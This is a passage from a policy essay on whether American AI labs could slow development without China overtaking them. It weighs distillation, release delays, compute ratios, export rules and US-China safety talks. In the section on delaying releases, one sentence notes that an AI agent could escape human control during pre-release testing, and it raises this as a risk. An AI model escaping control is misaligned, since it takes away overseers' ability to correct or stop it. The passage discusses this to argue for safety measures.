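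The effect of distillation is probably the least certain part. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged", because copying can improve some skills enormously, particularly where a company lacks its own way of training them, and do little for others. A single estimate in months averages over these differences. In the DeepSeek experiment, a small model learned from a much larger one, which is easier than building a frontier model from a competitor's answers. Moonshot AI denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture.

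ByteDance offers a rare test because its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 to stop distilling other companies' models. According to Hindustan Times, Zhang accepted that the company was falling behind as a result, but argued that distillation could keep closing the gap while making it difficult to surpass the leader. This evidence is useful because ByteDance had to give something up to follow the policy. But it is one company's account of its own position, and AI Under Heaven cites a report that ByteDance also wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

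The evidence is strong enough to conclude that Chinese progress depends at least partly on American progress, but not to estimate how many months of its lead the United States can safely give up.

### Delaying releases instead of development

A company can keep improving its models at full speed but wait longer before selling them. ChinaTalk treats this delay as a separate policy because its effect on the lead is almost the opposite of a compute cap's. Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy, while American companies kept improving theirs in private.

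Take ChinaTalk's estimate of a nine-month lead in development, of which seven months are visible in public releases. Now suppose American companies hold every model for six extra months, and Chinese companies release theirs immediately:

| How much Chinese progress depends on American releases | Lead in development | Lead between public releases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 9 months | 7 months |
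| Entirely | 15 months | 7 months |
| Half | 12 months | 4 months |
| Not at all | 9 months | 1 month |

The 15-month figure is too high, because the IFP estimate puts the lead at about 13 months even if China copies nothing. In the more realistic middle case, America's true lead would grow by three months, but the lead visible to customers and journalists would shrink by three months, so people would probably say China was catching up.

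ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some sales in the meantime but doubts that all of the money would go to Chinese companies. A customer might keep using an older American model instead.

Delaying a model's release reduces some dangers more than others. It gives testers time to find out whether criminals could use the model for cyberattacks, and software makers time to fix weaknesses. It does not slow recursive self-improvement inside the company, which is one of Amodei's two reasons for pacing. An agent can also escape human control during testing, before release. To reduce those dangers, companies would have to slow development itself.

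### What could make slowing down more costly

If Chinese companies could copy less, they might compensate by getting more from each chip. AI Under Heaven credits them with leading the world in efficiency research, and Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that efficiency is one of the main aims of Chinese policymakers and companies.

Companies need compute to find efficient methods, not just to use them, because researchers have to run many experiments. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to find better methods faster than companies with many. Discoveries also spread between the two countries. If DeepSeek publishes a way to halve the cost of training, an American company can use it too, and the ratio between the two companies' effective compute stays the same. Chinese efficiency would threaten the American lead mainly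 if Chinese companies began to keep their best methods secret. Anthropic sees signs that some are already keeping their best models private.

China's domestic chips are a more serious problem for a long slowdown. In Rhodium Group's scenarios with strict enforcement of American controls, the ratio of American to Chinese compute reaches 12 in 2027 and is between 5 and 17 by 2030, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers, the ratio falls to 5 or 3 by 2030. By the IFP's conversion, a ratio of 17 corresponds to a lead of about 13 months before accounting for distillation, and a ratio of 3 to about five months.

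A slowdown of a few months would end before Chinese factories could change much. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. The United States can't assume that today's gap would last through a slowdown of several years.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, could change all of these conclusions. Anthropic argues that more compute produces better methods, and that the advantage will compound as AI does more of the research. Rhodium Group says the fundamental question in the debate is whether such AI would give the leader a decisive advantage or have more gradual effects.

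Suppose American companies reach a point where automating research with AI could double their speed, but a rule prohibits this. China is seven months behind and has no such rule. The lead stays the same for seven months, until Chinese companies reach that point and double their own speed. It then shrinks by a month every month and disappears after 14 months in all.

Distillation might not help China much at that stage. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories think recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. Fewer chips would also limit how many experiments AI researchers could run. The danger is real and justifies planning to review a slowdown before China could reach the same stage, but it doesn't show that slowing down must fail from the first month.

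Secret models mostly have the opposite effect, since they make the American lead longer than it appears. The lead a country can use up by slowing down is also the time its rival will need to reach today's frontier, which scaling01 put at about 11 months for Mythos Preview. Neither adjustment is easy to use in policy, because a government would have to trust companies' accounts of models that outsiders can't test.

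### Tighter controls in 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict China's largest source of American compute. The rule covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, it took effect three days later, and some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

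Lin cites a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 had already missed its expected November release, and that the new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot AI said its major releases might come more than a year apart, instead of roughly six months, if the company lost all its overseas compute. These are early reports from unnamed people, and a company may prefer to blame Washington for a delay with other causes, but they suggest that American decisions can change the speed of Chinese development within months.

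American companies have also made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. According to Anthropic's early evidence, the new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue. At OpenAI, testers trying to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before the changes and less than 1% afterwards, according to ChinaTalk.

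A 99% cut in data reduces what Chinese companies learn by less than 99%. If 1% to 10% of the 180 million messages remain, that leaves 1.8 million to 18 million, which may include the most useful ones. Anthropic expects people to find ways around the measures. Hiding a model's reasoning also offers less protection in programming, because the finished code is valuable in itself.

Kyle Chan told Lin that limits on distillation would affect Chinese companies sooner, because they use copied answers to refine existing models. He said limits on compute would do more damage to the large training runs behind new flagship models. If both limits hold and the IFP is right, the measured lag should grow towards 13 months. If the lag stays near seven months, distillation probably mattered less than the IFP thought, or Chinese companies found substitutes.

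These controls have a drawback for anyone who wants them in order to slow down safely, because the less Chinese companies can copy, the more independent their progress becomes and the closer Amodei's premise comes to being true. With no distillation at all, the United States would have a longer lead, but using it to slow down would no longer slow China. The controls probably still give the United States more time overall, because a 13-month lead over an independent rival leaves more room than a 6.5-month lead over a partly dependent one.

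### What the two governments have said about slowing down together

If both countries kept an agreement to slow down, neither would gain on the other, so the limit in Amodei's argument would no longer apply. Amodei includes global coordination as the third step but stresses how hard it would be to verify. Outside evaluators can monitor Anthropic because the company gives them access. China would have to accept something similar at its companies, and the United States would have to accept it at all of its own.

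The official response in September was negative on both sides. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-run *Global Times* calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That reaction is unsurprising, since the essay containing his proposal also asks for tighter controls on China. Chinese academics object to the campaign against distillation for similar reasons. A memo from Fudan University (2026) describes American policy as an effort to keep access to frontier AI in line with America's interests.

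The two presidents have since made more progress on AI safety than on the pace of AI development. In late September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had agreed to create a channel for discussing safety. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the chip rule. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

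A day later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to create joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave one concrete point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Keeping that promise could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it would not limit how fast a country trains new models.

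None of these statements commits either country to slowing down. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A joint slowdown would need at least a common definition of what to limit, such as the compute used in a training run, and a way for each side to check that the other is complying.
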